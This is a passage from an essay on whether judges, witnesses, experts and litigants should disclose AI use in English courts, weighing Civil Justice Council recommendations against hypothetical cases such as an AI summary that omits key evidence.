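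Another reason to disclose judges' use of AI is to maintain confidence in the courts. A father who learned from a newspaper that AI had summarised the evidence about his children would probably wonder what else the court had kept from him. But in the study of tribunal hearings that Sargeant reviewed, far fewer people thought the process was fair when AI was used, so disclosure might reduce confidence, at least at first. That is a poor reason not to disclose, because open justice lets people form their own view of the courts, and people who trust the courts only because they don't know about the AI may lose that trust when they find out.

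Opponents of disclosure can reply that judges have never listed their aids. A judgment doesn't mention the spellchecker, the search engine or the colleague who suggested a clearer structure, and few people would want it to. If judges had to mention every use of AI, most judgments would soon include the same sentence, and readers would learn nothing from it. That seems especially likely now that AI is built into the programs judges write with.

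A judge is also responsible for every word of a judgment, even if a person or an AI tool suggested it. Law360 reported that Birss once imagined a judge apologising for citing a non-existent case and blaming the AI, which he called "obviously ridiculous". He is right that AI is no excuse, but holding the judge responsible for an error doesn't help anyone find it.

The last objection is that disclosure would invite appeals over trivial uses. Most would fail, but a judge has to read even a hopeless application, and AI has made such applications much easier to write. Mr Justice Mellor, who spoke on the same panel as Birss, ruled in 2024 that the computer scientist Craig Wright did not invent bitcoin. He said Wright then filed 900 pages of grounds of appeal, with many hallucinated cases. A sentence about Copilot at the end of a judgment would give a litigant like Wright material for a few dozen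 more pages.

### An inconsistency check and a summary of evidence

These arguments lead to different conclusions depending on what the AI did. Suppose the judge in the kitchen dispute has written a judgment for the homeowner and asks Copilot to look for inconsistencies. It flags a conflict between paragraph 12, in which the builder never inspected the stone, and paragraph 30, in which he inspected it twice. The judge checks the evidence, finds that paragraph 30 is wrong and corrects it.

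The opponents of disclosure are right here. Telling the builder about this would achieve very little and would mainly give him something else to complain about. Any remaining inconsistencies are in the text of the final judgment, and he can look for them himself, perhaps with the same software.

If the check led the judge to change the result after the parties had seen a draft, however, they would be entitled to know why the judge now thought the builder should win. They would need an explanation about the evidence, and it hardly matters whether Copilot or the judge's own reflection prompted the change.

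Now suppose the judge used a summary of the bundle before deciding, and the summary left out the builder's text message about the wrong adhesive. The homeowner loses, and the judgment doesn't show whether the judge rejected the message or missed it.

If the judgment said that the judge had used AI to summarise the documents, the homeowner would have a reason to be suspicious, but he would not know what the summary had missed. He would need to see the summary, preferably before the decision. If the court sent it to both sides and gave them a week to reply, he would notice straight away that his best evidence was missing. This might prevent some appeals.

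If the court shared the summary with both parties, the builder's solicitor might spend the week trying to make it more favourable to the builder, while the homeowner, who has no lawyer, might not reply at all. The court could reduce this problem by accepting only a short list of errors and omissions, with page numbers. In a small claim with 30 pages of documents, the judge would work faster without a summary.

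A judge can easily show the parties a neutral AI summary of what each witness said. But if the judge had asked for the five biggest weaknesses in the builder's evidence, sharing the answer would reveal which way the judge was leaning, much as sharing private notes would. Keeping the answer private is also a problem, because a one-sided document is more likely to influence the decision than a neutral one. It would be safer for judges not to ask such questions until they have read the evidence.

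A sensible rule would be for judges to tell the parties they used AI when the parties could use that information to correct a mistake the judgment wouldn't reveal. This would cover a summary or chronology of disputed evidence that the judge relied on, but not spelling, emails or a final check for inconsistencies. It would also cover anonymisation, since a mother is more likely than the judge to realise that mentioning her village's only bakery would identify her. Some cases would still be a matter of judgement, such as when a judge glanced at a summary and then read everything.

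### What witnesses, experts and lawyers must declare

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on how to improve the civil courts, has considered much the same problem for lawyers. In January 2025 it decided to set up a working group on AI in court documents. The group's task, according to the Council's *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, was to consider whether rules were needed for "the use of AI by legal representatives", so it did not cover judges' own use.

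The Council's final report, dated 29 October 2026, makes 15 recommendations. It recommends that people declare the use of AI in preparing witness statements and expert reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). It does not recommend declarations for lawyers' advocacy, such as the written arguments they send to the judge before a hearing.

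When the working group consulted on the proposals earlier in the year, it said that declarations should essentially be for cases where AI has "been used to generate evidence" for the court to rely on (quoted in Whittaker, *Court documents and AI*). Transcription and spellchecking would not need one. According to the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), the group aimed to balance using the technology to improve access to justice with maintaining confidence in the rule of law.

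This is a sensible place to draw the line. A witness statement is valuable because it contains what the witness remembers. If the driver in the traffic light case said, "I was doing about 30, I think," and a chatbot changed this to "I maintained a safe and appropriate speed," the court would lose both her estimate and her doubt about it. Nobody could recover them by checking the sentence against a law report. In an extreme example, Wright produced a 700-page witness statement a week before his trial, and Mellor had no doubt that AI had helped him write it, Law360 reported.

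Expert reports raise a similar problem, because the court wants the expert's own opinion. Experts already have to identify the material they rely on and say who carried out any tests, so a declaration about AI extends an existing duty. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that by 9 November a judge had told expert witnesses to be open about their use of AI, in line with the Council's recommendation.

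According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the working group suggested that lawyers' existing duties to the court might be enough for advocacy. Lawyers must check the accuracy of AI-assisted work before submitting it. The other side can also look up the cases and answer the argument, so it matters less who or what wrote the first draft.

| Document | Declare AI use? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
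| Witness statement | Yes, under the Council's recommendations | The court relies on the witness's own memory |
| Expert report | Yes, under the Council's recommendations | The court relies on the expert's own opinion |
| Lawyer's written argument | No | Lawyers already have a duty to check it |
| Judgment | Not generally, under the October 2025 guidance | The judge is personally responsible for it |

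The Council's recommendations are not yet rules. Birss now chairs the Council as Master of the Rolls, so he is well placed to advance them.

### Litigants in person

Lawyers' professional duties can't justify exempting people who have no lawyer from declaring their use of AI. A litigant in person can mislead the court by accident and has no regulator. But a compulsory declaration might not achieve much, because many people don't know that the answer at the top of a search page came from AI, and some would fear that admitting they used AI would count against them. Judges can already ask about AI when a document looks suspicious, and that is probably better if they ask politely.

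Birss has some sympathy with these litigants. According to Rose, he acknowledged in a speech reported in October 2026 that AI was opening up access to justice despite the problems it brought. He suggested a strict page limit, which would curb the length of AI-drafted claims without banning the software that helped people write them. He said that, as Master of the Rolls, he wanted to think about how civil justice "remains accessible for individuals and small businesses".

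In the family courts, the content may be a bigger problem than the length. According to a report covered in *Family law AI tools “could make conflict worse”* (Hilborne, 2026), AI tools could undermine efforts by policymakers and professionals "to de-escalate conflict". For example, a father who asks a chatbot for the strongest case against his former wife may get ten fluent pages about her failings, when he needs an arrangement for picking up the children on Fridays. Declaring that he had used AI would not make those pages less hurtful.

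### Whether the same reasons apply to judges

A judgment isn't evidence, and it resembles a lawyer's argument in that a trained professional puts their name to it and readers can check its citations and reasoning. Under the Council's approach, a judge who used Copilot to tidy a draft or test it for inconsistencies would not have to declare it.

It is harder to say whether judges should disclose using AI to summarise evidence. A judge may rely on the summary as an account of what the witnesses said, which makes it more like the documents for which the Council wants people to declare their use of AI. The Council's treatment of experts is also hard to reconcile with the view that taking responsibility makes disclosure unnecessary. Experts take responsibility for every word of their reports and owe their main duty to the court, but they would still have to declare their use of AI.

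A good reason to treat experts differently is that a barrister can cross-examine them. If an engineer declares that AI analysed his photographs of the worktops, the barrister can ask what he checked. Nobody can cross-examine the judge, so a declaration in the judgment would be much less useful than one in an expert's report. To give the parties a comparable chance to find mistakes, the judge would have to show them the summary before deciding.
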